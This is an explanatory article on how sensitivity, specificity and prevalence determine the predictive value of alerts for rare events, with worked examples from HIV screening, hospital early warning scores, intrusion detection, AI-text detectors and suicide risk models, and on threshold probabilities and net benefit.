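# Interpreting the positive predictive value of alerts for rare events

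## How do sensitivity, specificity and prevalence combine into predictive values?

Blood banks test donations for HIV, hospitals score patients for signs that they are about to deteriorate, and security teams scan computer logs for break-ins. Newer monitors watch AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, for signs that an attacker has hijacked one. Each of these detectors of rare events examines many cases, nearly all harmless, and raises an alert on a few.

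The *positive predictive value* (PPV) of a detector, which machine-learning researchers call precision, is the share of its alerts that are events. When events are rare, the PPV is usually low, meaning that most alerts are false, even if the detector is seldom wrong about any one case. The *negative predictive value* (NPV), the share of unflagged cases that are not events, is close to 100%. Both values depend on the detector and on how common the event is among the cases it examines, and both can be calculated by counting cases.

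### The four outcomes and the measures built on them

Suppose a detector examines 100,000 cases, of which 100 are events. It flags 90% of the events, or 90, and misses the other 10. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 non-events, which produces 999 false alerts, and does not flag the other 98,901.

| | Event | Not an event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true alerts) | 999 (false alerts) | 1,089 |
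| Not flagged | 10 (missed events) | 98,901 (correctly left alone) | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

All the standard measures are ratios of numbers in this table.

| Measure | Ratio | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | true alerts / events | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| Specificity | non-events left alone / non-events | 98,901 / 99,900 = 99% |
| False-positive rate | false alerts / non-events | 999 / 99,900 = 1% |
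| Prevalence (base rate) | events / cases | 100 / 100,000 = 0.1% |
| Alert rate | alerts / cases | 1,089 / 100,000 = 1.09% |
| PPV (precision) | true alerts / alerts | 90 / 1,089 = 8.3% |
| NPV | non-events left alone / unflagged cases | 98,901 / 98,911 = 99.99% |
| Residual risk | missed events / unflagged cases | 10 / 98,911 = 0.01% |
| Number needed to evaluate | alerts / true alerts | 1,089 / 90 = 12.1 |

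Sensitivity, specificity and the false-positive rate have events or non-events in the denominator, so measuring them requires knowing beforehand which cases are events. To evaluate a detector, a laboratory assembles known events and known non-events and counts the flags in each group. Somebody who receives an alert knows that the detector has flagged the case and wants to know whether it is an event, so the relevant denominator is the number of alerts. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, calls sensitivity and specificity useless to a clinician with a result in hand, because the clinician wants the inverse probabilities.

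People use the phrase "false alarm rate" for both the share of non-events that trigger an alert and the share of alerts that are false. Here, the 999 false alerts are 1% of the non-events and 92% of the alerts.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) uses these figures for a hypothetical defence against callers who impersonate someone with synthetic voice or video. Out of 100,000 interactions, 100 are attacks. The defence stops 90 of them and interrupts 999 legitimate conversations, or about eleven false alarms for every attack stopped. The paper's definition of sensitivity is stricter than usual, because it counts an attack as caught only if the victim has not yet complied, but the arithmetic is the same.

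### From counts to formulas

Nothing in the calculation depends on there being 100,000 cases. Write N for the number of cases, p for prevalence, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, and the four cells of the table become:

```
true alerts           = N × p × Se
false alerts          = N × (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)
missed events         = N × p × (1 − Se)
correctly left alone  = N × (1 − p) × Sp
```

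The PPV is true alerts divided by all alerts, and the NPV is the cases correctly left alone divided by all unflagged cases. N appears in every term and cancels:

```
PPV = p × Se / [p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)]

NPV = (1 − p) × Sp / [(1 − p) × Sp + p × (1 − Se)]
```

With the numbers above, the PPV is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or 8.3%. This is Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability of an alert given an event into the probability of an event given an alert. In *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015) give the PPV formula for scores that hospitals use to spot deteriorating patients. They also clarify that the formula uses the prevalence among the cases examined, which may be quite different from the rate in the general population. This applies to any detector.

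The denominator of the PPV formula is the share of all cases that the detector flags, true and false together. That is the alert rate, so the formula shortens to

```
PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / alert rate
```

This version is useful because anyone who runs a detector can get the alert rate from its logs without investigating any alerts. Since sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, the PPV cannot exceed the prevalence divided by the alert rate. A detector that flags 1,089 cases when only 100 events exist cannot have a PPV above 9.2%. The prevalence may be hard to estimate, which makes this limit uncertain too.

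### The odds form

Odds make the same calculation easier to do in one's head and easier to understand. Before the detector runs, the odds that a case is an event are 100 to 99,900, or 1:999. The detector then acts as a sieve. It keeps 90% of the events and 1% of the non-events, so among the cases it keeps, events are 90 times as common relative to non-events as they were at the start. That factor is the *likelihood ratio* of an alert:

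```
likelihood ratio of an alert = Se / (1 − Sp) = 0.90 / 0.01 = 90

odds after an alert = 1:999 × 90 = 90:999, or about 1:11
```

Odds of 1:11 mean one true alert for every eleven false ones, which is the PPV of 8.3% again.

The likelihood ratio for an unflagged case is (1 − Se) / Sp, which is 0.10 / 0.99 or about 0.1. This lowers the odds of the event from 1:999 to about 1:9,890.

The odds form separates the detector's likelihood ratio, here 90, from the odds of an event in the setting where it is installed, here 1:999. It also shows why an alert can be strong evidence and still probably be false. Multiplying the odds by 90 raises the probability of an event from 1 in 1,000 to only about 1 in 12. At this prevalence, an alert would need a likelihood ratio above 999 to be more likely true than false.

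### Why specificity matters most

If the detector's sensitivity rose from 90% to 100%, it would catch all 100 events but still raise 999 false alerts, so the PPV would increase only from 8.3% to 9.1% (100 / 1,099). If sensitivity stayed at 90% and specificity rose from 99% to 99.9%, false alerts would fall from 999 to about 100, and the PPV would increase to 47%.

The two improvements are so unequal because the likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. A sensitivity of 0.90 can grow by at most a ninth before it reaches 1, while the false-positive rate can shrink tenfold, a hundredfold or more. Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but removes nine out of ten false alerts. For rare events, it is therefore much safer to compare detectors by their false-positive rates than by their specificities, which are all just under 100%.

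For half the alerts to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.09%, which would give 90 false alerts among the 99,900 cases without the event, matching the 90 true alerts. As a rule of thumb, alerts for a rare event are more often true than false only if the false-positive rate is below sensitivity times prevalence. If the event were ten times rarer, the threshold would be 0.009%.

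The same effect appears at less extreme prevalences. Romero-Brufau and colleagues consider a hospital score with 99% sensitivity at a prevalence of 2 deteriorations per 100 patient-days. About two thirds of its alerts are true at 99% specificity, but only a third are true at 96%. The three-point drop in specificity raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 4%, which quadruples the number of false alerts.

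Ho and colleagues set out the two levers side by side. Sensitivity is 90% in every row and there are always 100,000 interactions:

| Prevalence | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The PPVs of 47.6% and 47.4% nearly match because making attacks ten times as common and cutting the false positive rate to a tenth both multiply the odds that an alert is a real attack by about ten. The most popular summary of detector quality, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen event a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event. As Ho and colleagues point out, a detector's AUROC would be identical at all three prevalences, even though its PPV runs from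 0.9% to 47.6%.

Computer security met this problem early. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), imagined a modest installation with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. It writes about a million audit records a day and suffers perhaps two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 items to check per day, of which 2 are intrusions, a prevalence of 2 in 100,000. From there the arithmetic is short:

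- With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the system raises 2 true alarms and 1 false alarm a day, for a PPV of about 66%.
- Cutting detection to 70% at the same false-positive rate lowers the PPV only to about 58%.
- With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day beside the 2 true ones, and the PPV is about 2%.

Reducing the detection rate by almost a third lowers the PPV by eight points, while a hundredfold rise in false positives brings it close to zero. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. On his installation, the detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would produce roughly 1,000 false alarms a day and have a PPV under 0.2%.

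Axelsson acknowledged that his inputs were assumptions, because figures for real intrusion attempts were hard to find. But his conclusion holds even if those inputs are far off. Intrusions would have to become enormously more frequent before the false-positive rate stopped dominating the predictive value. He expected them to become rarer relative to log data, since faster computers produce more data and intrusions were unlikely to keep pace. More than two decades later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, judged that the fallacy "remains in effect" and that the field still lacked a clear idea of how low the false-alarm rate has to be.

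### What the negative predictive value adds

An NPV of 99.99% is meaningful only when compared with the NPV of a detector that never fires. Of the 100,000 cases, 99,900 are non-events, so that detector has an NPV of 99.9% despite finding no events. A detector that flagged 1% of cases at random would have the same NPV.

| Detector | Sensitivity | NPV | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fires | 0% | 99.900% | 1 in 1,000 |
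| Flags 1% of cases at random | 1% | 99.900% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Specificity 99% | 50% | 99.949% | 1 in 1,979 |
| Specificity 99% | 90% | 99.990% | 1 in 9,891 |
| Specificity 99% | 99% | 99.999% | 1 in 98,902 |

The negative predictive values (NPVs) of a useless detector and an almost perfect one differ by no more than a tenth of a percentage point. Axelsson noticed the same effect in his own equations and called it the base-rate fallacy in reverse. The NPV stays near 1 whatever the detection rate, because the terms for non-intrusions dominate the formula.

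The differences are visible in the residual risk. For an unflagged case, the chance of being an event falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,900, roughly a tenfold reduction. This reduction comes almost entirely from sensitivity, because when alerts are few, the residual risk is close to the prevalence times the share of events that the detector misses. False positives therefore greatly reduce the PPV with little effect on the NPV, while missed events mainly raise the residual risk.

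Of the 100 events, 90 are among the 1,089 flagged cases and the other 10 are among the 98,911 unflagged ones, so about 1% of the cases contain 90% of the events. Without the detector, a person would have to check an average of 1,000 cases to find each event. If they checked only the flagged cases, they would have to check about 12.

Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector classifies correctly, has the same defect as the NPV. It is 98.99% for the detector in the example and 99.9% for the one that never fires. Habibzadeh describes the number needed to misdiagnose, a measure meant to be easier for physicians to grasp. It is the number of people one must test to get one wrong result, whether a false positive or a false negative. Here it is 99 for the working detector and 1,000 for the one that never fires, so the useless detector looks ten times better. The measure counts a needless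 check and a missed event as equally bad, which they seldom are when events are rare and serious. Whether one true alert in twelve is good enough depends on how bad a missed event is compared with a needless check.

### A blood donor and a suspicious essay

Romero-Brufau and colleagues describe how, about twenty years before their article, one of them tried to work out how likely it was that an 18-year-old college student had HIV. She had given blood and then received a letter about her HIV tests. Her ELISA, the laboratory's antibody screening test, was repeatedly reactive, and her western blot, a different antibody test, was indeterminate.

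The ELISA had a sensitivity of almost 100% and a specificity of 99.5%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 200. But the infection rate among women like her was then about 1 in 5,000. Among 100,000 such students, 20 would have HIV and all 20 would test positive. Of the 99,980 without it, 0.5%, or about 500, would also test positive. So about 20 of 520 positive results would be true, and her chance of infection given a positive result was about 4%.

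The 4% is calculated from the ELISA's figures alone and leaves out the indeterminate blot. Her ELISA was reactive more than once, but it would be wrong to multiply the odds by 200 a second time, because the repeat is not independent evidence. Whatever in a healthy person's blood causes one false reaction may well cause another when the laboratory repeats the same test.

The answer here depends mostly on the student's low prior chance of having HIV, which is specific to her. For a person from a group in which one in ten has HIV, the same test result would imply a chance of about 96%. A letter that reports a reactive test without mentioning prevalence omits the number that matters most to its reader.

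The second case, from Schnell's *Who Wrote This?* (2026), is an instructor who runs a student's essay through software meant to recognise AI-written text. The hypothetical detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%. If AI wrote 1% of the essays, then 10,000 essays include 100 by AI and 9,900 by students. The detector flags 95 of the AI essays and 495 of the students' own, so the PPV is 16%. If AI wrote half of the essays, the same detector flags 4,750 of the 5,000 AI essays and 250 of the 5,000 student essays, so the PPV is 95%.

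Germany's public health institute, the Robert Koch Institute, used a similar contrast to explain rapid antigen tests for the coronavirus. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) repeats the institute's numbers. A test with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity has a PPV of 2.0% when 5 in 10,000 people are infected, and 81.6% when 1,000 in 10,000 are.

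These comparisons assume that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed as prevalence changes, which is sometimes false. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, an article on the joint assessment of the two predictive values, states that the assumption holds only if whether the person has the disease is the only thing that affects the test result. AI-text detectors have violated this condition badly. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven widely used detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers. The average false-positive rate was 61.3%. At that rate, the likelihood ratio of a flag cannot exceed about 1.6, so a flag provides very little evidence at any prevalence. Later detectors may do better, but specificity still depends on the population as well as the detector, and a figure from one population may not hold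 in another. Ho and colleagues warn that a benchmark can also understate a detector's specificity on ordinary traffic if it is full of deliberately difficult harmless cases.

### Mistaking sensitivity for predictive value

Schnell's imaginary detector has a PPV of exactly 95% when half the essays are by AI, the same as its sensitivity. PPV equals sensitivity times prevalence divided by the alert rate, so PPV and sensitivity are equal only when the detector raises as many alerts as there are events. This happens on a test set that is half events if the detector's sensitivity and specificity are equal. Someone who has only seen a detector tested on such a balanced set could mistake PPV for sensitivity without noticing. In the example with 100,000 cases, there are almost eleven alerts for every event, so the PPV is about an eleventh of the sensitivity.

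Psychologists use the term "inverse fallacy" for the mistake of reading "90% of events trigger an alert" as "90% of alerts are events". A related mistake is base-rate neglect, which means giving prevalence too little weight or ignoring it.

Eddy (1982), in *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, asked an informal sample of physicians to estimate the chance that a woman with a breast mass has cancer after a positive mammogram. He told them to assume that the mass had a 1% chance of being malignant before the test, and that mammograms are positive for about 80% of malignant masses and about 10% of benign ones. About 95 out of 100 physicians gave an answer near 75%, but the correct answer is between 7% and 8%.

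Their estimates were close to the sensitivity but wrong by a factor of ten. An informal sample is weak evidence for a precise error rate, but later studies have repeatedly found the same mistake, sometimes in people whose job is to explain test results. According to *Explaining computation of predictive values*, a report on a randomized trial of teaching methods, half of the AIDS counsellors in one study told low-risk clients that a positive HIV test made infection absolutely certain. That advice would have overstated the 18-year-old donor's probability of infection by 96 percentage points.

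Much of the difficulty seems to come from percentages. In 1995 the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage proposed stating such problems in *natural frequencies*, which *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* defines as "frequency counts that preserve base rates". *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives the mammogram problem in this form. Of 10,000 women who attend screening, 100 have breast cancer, and 80 of those 100 have a positive mammogram. Of the 9,900 women without cancer, 950 also have a positive mammogram. So of the 1,030 women with a positive mammogram, 80 have cancer, or 7.8%.

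Natural frequencies preserve base rates because they come from dividing a single population, first by disease and then by test result. The 80 and the 950 therefore already include the prevalence, and the reader only has to divide 80 by their sum. "80 out of 100 women with cancer and 10 out of 100 women without it" also consists of counts, but it makes the two groups equal in size, so the reader must put the prevalence back in. According to *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, readers have two pieces of information to combine with natural frequencies and three with percentages.

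Natural frequencies help people solve these problems much more often, but most people still get the answer wrong. In the most quoted result, from a study of 160 gynecologists, 21% found the right answer from probabilities and 87% from natural frequencies. According to *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, the 87% came after the doctors had been trained to translate probabilities into natural frequencies, so the comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the format by including the effect of the training. A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found that 24% of people solved such problems in natural frequencies, against 4% in probabilities. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) examines why the rest fail.

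Some of the failures reflect difficulty with arithmetic in general. Chapman and Liu (2009, *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*) gave questionnaires to 342 college students and found that natural frequencies helped mainly those who scored high in numeracy.

Medical training does not make up the difference. Hefter and colleagues gave eight diagnostic problems, with all the numbers in percentages, to 30 physicians from two German hospitals and 56 psychology and medical students. Between 65% and 93% of participants answered wrongly, depending on the problem. The researchers also asked participants how sure they were and scored each answer from −4 (wrong and very certain) to +4 (right and very certain). Physicians averaged −0.55 and students −0.83, a difference that was not significant. Specialists and senior physicians did better than junior doctors (−0.15 against −1.24), but the finding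 needs repeating because the groups had only 19 and 11 people. Answers to the open questions had to match the calculated value apart from rounding, so some of the "wrong" ones may have been sensible estimates. The negative averages are harder to explain away. They mean that participants' total confidence in their wrong answers exceeded their total confidence in their right ones, and someone who is confident that a positive result is nearly conclusive has little reason to ask about prevalence.

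## When is an alert worth having if most alerts are false?

A PPV of 8.3% may justify a phone call, but it is far too low to justify an operation. How good a detector has to be, and by which measure, depends on what people do when it raises an alert and when it doesn't.

### Three uses of a detector

Some detectors are used to *rule out* an event, which means people stop looking when there is no alert. A doctor who sends a patient home after a negative test relies on the remaining risk of disease being low, so ruling out an event requires high sensitivity.

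Other detectors *confirm* an event before somebody takes a serious step, such as operating on a patient or expelling a student. The PPV matters most for these detectors and usually has to be well above 50%, because every false alert leads directly to harm, such as an unnecessary operation.

A *safety net* adds alerts to a process that already looks for the event in other ways. Each alert prompts somebody to check a case, and unflagged cases get the same attention they would have received without the detector. Sensitivity is the share of events that the alerts flag, and the PPV determines how many alerts people have to check, on average, to find one real event.

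| Use | What people do with the result | Governing measure | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling out | Stop looking at unflagged cases | Residual risk (1 − NPV) | 1 in 9,891 |
| Confirming | Take costly action on flagged cases | PPV | 8.3% |
| Safety net | Check flagged cases, treat the rest as before | Sensitivity, with PPV or number needed to evaluate | 90%, with 12.1 checks per event |

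The same test can serve two of these uses at once. A blood bank that discards every donation with a reactive HIV test wastes only one bag of blood for each false positive. Telling the 18-year-old donor that she is infected is much more serious, and a 4% chance of infection is far too low to justify it.

People often judge safety nets by PPV alone, partly because it is easy to measure. In *Considering Sensitivity and Positive Predictive Value in Comparing the Performance of Triggers*, Nebeker, Stoddard and Rosen discuss automated triggers that search hospital records for harm caused by treatment. They call PPV a measure of efficiency and point out that it does not measure how many events a trigger misses. If 100 of 100,000 cases were events, a detector that flagged two cases, one of them an event, would have a PPV of 50% but miss 99 events.

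### Two sample scores for deteriorating patients

Romero-Brufau and colleagues argue that hospitals should drop the usual preconceptions about what makes a good PPV. A PPV below 50% on an ordinary diagnostic test means that most people who test positive get the wrong diagnosis, whereas a PPV of 50% on an early warning score means that staff examine two patients for every one who is deteriorating. That may be acceptable, they write, when the outcome is severe and often fatal and a brief assessment can confirm or dismiss the alert. They would look for such rare events only if delay makes the consequences worse and the test is cheap and easy to run.

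They illustrate the choice with two sample scores.

| | Red score | Blue score |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Sensitivity at the chosen cutoff | 85% | 70% |
| PPV | 11% | 30% |
| Alerts per day per 100 patients | 16 | 6 |
| Patients examined per event found | 9 | 3 |

Romero-Brufau and colleagues prefer the blue score, even though the red one has the higher AUROC, because the red score's sixteen calls a day would disrupt the ward and lead to alarm fatigue. They also warn against having too few alerts, since staff then forget how to respond to them. The figures are illustrative and only roughly consistent. With 2 deteriorations a day per 100 patients, the blue score finds 1.4 of them, so a PPV of 30% implies about five alerts a day rather than six.

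Whether the blue score is preferable also depends on how much staff time each check takes. The red score finds about 0.3 more deteriorating patients a day but raises ten more alerts, or roughly 33 extra checks for each extra patient found. If a check takes five minutes, that is less than three hours of staff time per extra patient, which some hospitals would gladly accept. The blue score looks much better if a check takes an hour and pulls a doctor away from somebody else.

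Romero-Brufau and colleagues consider the NPV useful mainly for ruling out deterioration, which is not what these scores are for. The blue score, for example, leaves about 94 patients unflagged each day, of whom 0.6 will deteriorate, so its NPV is over 99%. Yet a nurse who skipped the unflagged patients would miss 30% of deteriorations. Romero-Brufau and colleagues want the scores to serve as a safety net that doesn't replace clinical judgement.

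### The threshold probability

Whether a check is brief enough and an outcome grave enough can be put into a formula. Let c be the cost of a needless check, and let b be the gain from checking a case that is an event, after subtracting the cost of the check. If a case has probability p of being an event, checking it brings an expected gain of p × b and an expected loss of (1 − p) × c. It is worth checking if the gain is larger:

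```
p × b > (1 − p) × c

p > c / (b + c)
```

The right-hand side is the *threshold probability*. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives it in the same way for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient, with a profit P and a loss L in place of b and c. In medicine, the threshold goes back to Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives their version as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it, and H is how much worse off a healthy patient is with it. Multiplying top and bottom by H gives H / (B + H), the same formula.

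Suppose that in the running example a correct alert is worth 50 needless checks, so b = 50c. The threshold is then 1/51, or about 2%, and the detector's PPV of 8.3% is well above it. The 90 true alerts gain 4,500c, while the 999 false ones lose 999c. If a correct alert is worth only five needless checks, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%, and the detector's PPV is below it. The true alerts then gain only 450c against the same loss. Since there are 11.1 false alerts for every true one, we only need to know whether a correct alert is worth more or less than about eleven needless checks.

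Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, describe two probability thresholds for a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. Below the lower threshold, the disease is too unlikely to be worth a test. Above the upper one, it is so likely that the doctor should treat without testing. The same thresholds apply to the three uses of a detector. A safety-net alert has to lift a case above the lower threshold, and a confirming alert has to lift it above the upper one. Ruling out requires that cases without an alert fall below the lower threshold. In the running example, where the threshold for a check is 2%, an arbitrary case has only a 0.1% chance of being an event and doesn't justify a check, but a flagged case is likely enough to justify one.

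Many detectors predict future events, and for these b depends on whether anyone can prevent the event. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally bad side effect in 1% of the people who take it. Among people with a 10% risk, the drug prevents one heart attack and causes one side effect per hundred people, so 10% is the threshold for treatment. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%, so a better treatment makes a less accurate detector acceptable. Djulbegovic and colleagues give the general rule that the threshold equals the harm of the treatment divided by the relative reduction in risk, with an extra weight if the patient minds the harm more or less than the disease.

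Djulbegovic and colleagues concede that doctors seldom use the threshold model, because the thresholds it produces often look implausible beside the ones doctors act on. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, use it more modestly, asking only for a range of thresholds that a sensible person would accept. Their fictional urologist would do about ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer, which is a threshold of 10%. He thinks nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and he expects few patients to refuse one at a risk above 20%. If a detector is worth using at every threshold from 5% to 20%, the exact threshold doesn't matter.

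### Net benefit and decision curves

Passing the threshold means that a detector is better than nothing. To compare it with other detectors, or with checking everybody, one needs a total. *Net benefit* counts the true alerts and subtracts the false ones after converting them at the exchange rate c/b, which equals the odds at the threshold probability t:

```
net benefit = true alerts / N − (false alerts / N) × t / (1 − t)
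```

*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, an article on breast radiotherapy, traces net benefit to a formula by Peirce that adds up the profit from correct positive decisions and the loss from false ones. Net benefit is measured in true alerts. In the running example with b = 50c, the 999 false alerts cancel the benefit of about 20 of the 90 true ones, so the detector is worth as much as one that finds 70 events with no false alerts. With b = 5c, the false alerts would cancel the benefit of about 200 true ones, so the net benefit is negative.

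*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced a way to plot net benefit against the threshold. A *decision curve* has one line for each detector, one for acting on every case, and one for acting on none. Readers find their threshold on the horizontal axis and choose the option whose line is highest there.

For a detector with a yes-or-no output, the predictive values are enough to compare the options without a graph. Following the detector is better than checking nobody if the PPV is above the threshold, and better than checking everybody if the residual risk is below the threshold, because the unflagged cases are then not worth checking. The detector in the running example is therefore the best of the three options at any threshold between 0.01% and 8.3%.

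Vickers and colleagues (2016) describe 100 hypothetical men with raised levels of prostate specific antigen, 25 of whom have aggressive cancer. Doctors would normally offer all of them a biopsy. A new marker flags 72 of the men, including 22 of those with cancer, so following it spares 25 healthy men a biopsy but misses three cancers. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit per hundred men is 16.7 for biopsying everyone and 16.4 for following the marker, so the marker does slight harm. This is because 3 of the 28 unflagged men have cancer, a risk of 10.7%, which is high enough for a doctor with a 10% threshold to want a biopsy for them too. At a threshold of 20%, following the marker has the higher net benefit, 9.5 compared with 6.3. The marker's sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 33% are the same in both cases, so they don't show at which threshold it becomes worth using.

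Running the detector may have a cost for every case, flagged or not. Vickers and colleagues subtract this "test harm" from the net benefit. For rare events, it can easily exceed the gain from the alerts. With b = 50c, the running example yields a total gain of about 3,500c over 100,000 cases, or 0.035c per case. The detector is therefore not worth running if examining one case costs more than 3.5% of what a check costs. A score that a computer calculates from existing records can stay below this limit, but a scan or an interview usually can't.

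### Why the least certain alert has to pass

A PPV of 8.3% is an average across all alerts. Most detectors raise an alert when a score exceeds a cutoff, so alerts with scores far above the cutoff are more likely to be true than those just above it. The rule p > c / (b + c) applies to each case separately, so an alert that fails it is not worthwhile even if other alerts pass.

Suppose the 1,089 alerts in the running example divide like this, with b = 50c:

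| Alerts | Number | Events | PPV | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 200 | 80 | 40% | 3,880c |
| Scores near the cutoff | 889 | 10 | 1.1% | −379c |
| All alerts | 1,089 | 90 | 8.3% | 3,501c |

The detector as a whole passes the 2% threshold, but it would do more good if its owner raised the cutoff and gave up the 889 lowest-scoring alerts. Missing ten more events is uncomfortable, but it follows from accepting the threshold, because only about 1.1% of those alerts are true. The correct cutoff is the score at which the chance of an event equals the threshold probability. A high PPV can also be a sign that the cutoff is too high. If the threshold is 2% and even the least certain alert has a 10% chance of being true, the detector is leaving out cases that deserve a check.

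Real scores show the same decline. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, Simon, Johnson and colleagues (2018) built models that estimate suicide risk from health records. Among visits to mental health specialists with scores in the top 5%, 5.4% were followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days and 0.26% by a suicide death. *Machine Learning Prediction of Suicide Risk Does Not Identify Patients Without Traditional Risk Factors* (Cruz, Shortreed and colleagues, 2022) reports rates of 10.4% and 0.62% for the top 1%. For visits in the top 5% but not the top 1%, the rates were therefore about 4.2% and 0.17%. A clinic that extended its alerts from the top 1% to the top 5% should judge the extension by those lower rates, which still overstate the risk for visits right at the 95th percentile.

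Placing the cutoff correctly requires risk scores that are accurate probabilities. Dividing all of a model's risk estimates by ten would not change its AUROC, but as Vickers and colleagues note in their guide, a man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer might get an estimate of 4%. He would then decline a biopsy he ought to have.

### Counting only what the detector adds

The calculation so far counts all 90 events that the detector flags as benefits of the detector. But people find many events without a safety net, and an alert about a patient whom a doctor is already treating adds little. Steyerberg, Pencina and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing the incremental value of diagnostic and prognostic markers*, review ways to measure what a new marker adds to the information doctors already have. For alerts, the simplest way is to recalculate the PPV without the redundant ones.

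Suppose that ordinary care finds 80 of the 100 events, and that the detector is just as likely to flag the events that care misses as the ones it finds. Of the 20 missed events it flags 18. The other 72 true alerts are redundant, while all 999 false alerts remain:

```
new events found       = 0.90 × 20       = 18
non-redundant alerts   = 18 + 999        = 1,017
PPV of those alerts    = 18 / 1,017      = 1.8%
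```

At b = 50c the threshold is 1.96%, so a detector that seemed to pass by a factor of four now narrowly fails. The 18 new events are worth 900c, less than the 999c cost of the false alerts. If ordinary care found 77 events instead of 80, the detector would pass.

The assumption of independence probably overstates the detector's value. Events that staff miss tend to have faint or unusual signs, and a detector that uses the same records may miss them too. If all ten events that the detector misses are among the 20 that staff miss, it catches only ten of the events that staff miss, and the PPV of the non-redundant alerts falls to 1.0%. In the best case, it flags all 20, and the gain of 1,000c barely exceeds the cost of 999c.

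Somebody may have to look at a redundant alert before recognising it as redundant, which adds work. But the alert may also prompt action earlier than ordinary care would have. Early warning scores are mainly meant to do this, so an alert about an event that staff would have noticed some hours later deserves partial credit. Either way, a detector's PPV in a test set overstates its worth in a place where people are already good at finding the event.

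### The dispute over suicide prediction

Psychiatrists have argued over these questions for years, because health systems can now score every patient for suicide risk and suicide is very rare. In Cruz and colleagues' data, 0.02% of visits to mental health specialists were followed by a suicide within 90 days. The top 1% of scores captured 23% of those deaths, but more than 99% of the alerts at that cutoff would still be false.

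Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*, reviewed 17 suicide prediction models, most of which had a PPV below 1% for deaths. Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, quote the verdict that the models' "accuracy of predicting a future event is near 0". They also mention a review with targets of 80% sensitivity and 50% specificity, in which all 35 studies were judged either at high risk of bias or not accurate enough. Those targets are strange for a rare event. A model that just met them would flag about half of all patients and have a likelihood ratio of 1.6, while a model with 48% sensitivity and 95% specificity would fail despite a likelihood ratio of nearly 10.

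*Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, a study of US veterans, gives critics' two main objections to these models. When PPV is low, acting on the alerts would subject many people who will never die by suicide to "excessive intrusion or coercion". When sensitivity is low, most suicides occur among patients classified as low-risk, and that label may falsely reassure doctors. The first is a sound objection to using a model to confirm that a patient is at risk, and the second to using it to rule that out, but neither shows that a model is useless as a safety net. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide risk prediction* (2023) makes a similar distinction. A low PPV makes the models unsuitable for deciding on involuntary psychiatric holds, but they may still help clinicians decide whom to ask further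 questions or offer scarce therapy.

Kessler and colleagues (2019), in *Suicide prediction models*, call the existing tools suboptimal but dispute that they have no clinical value. According to *Sequential Clinical Decision Making*, an online tutorial on their argument, they would replace PPV with net benefit and use models mainly to screen out low-risk patients, which would free time for the uncertain cases. Screening people out proved hard in the tutorial's own simulation of 5,000 people, 240 of whom had a serious event. To miss none of the 240, the first-stage model needed a cutoff so low that it cleared only 506 people and sent 4,252 people without the event on to the next assessment.

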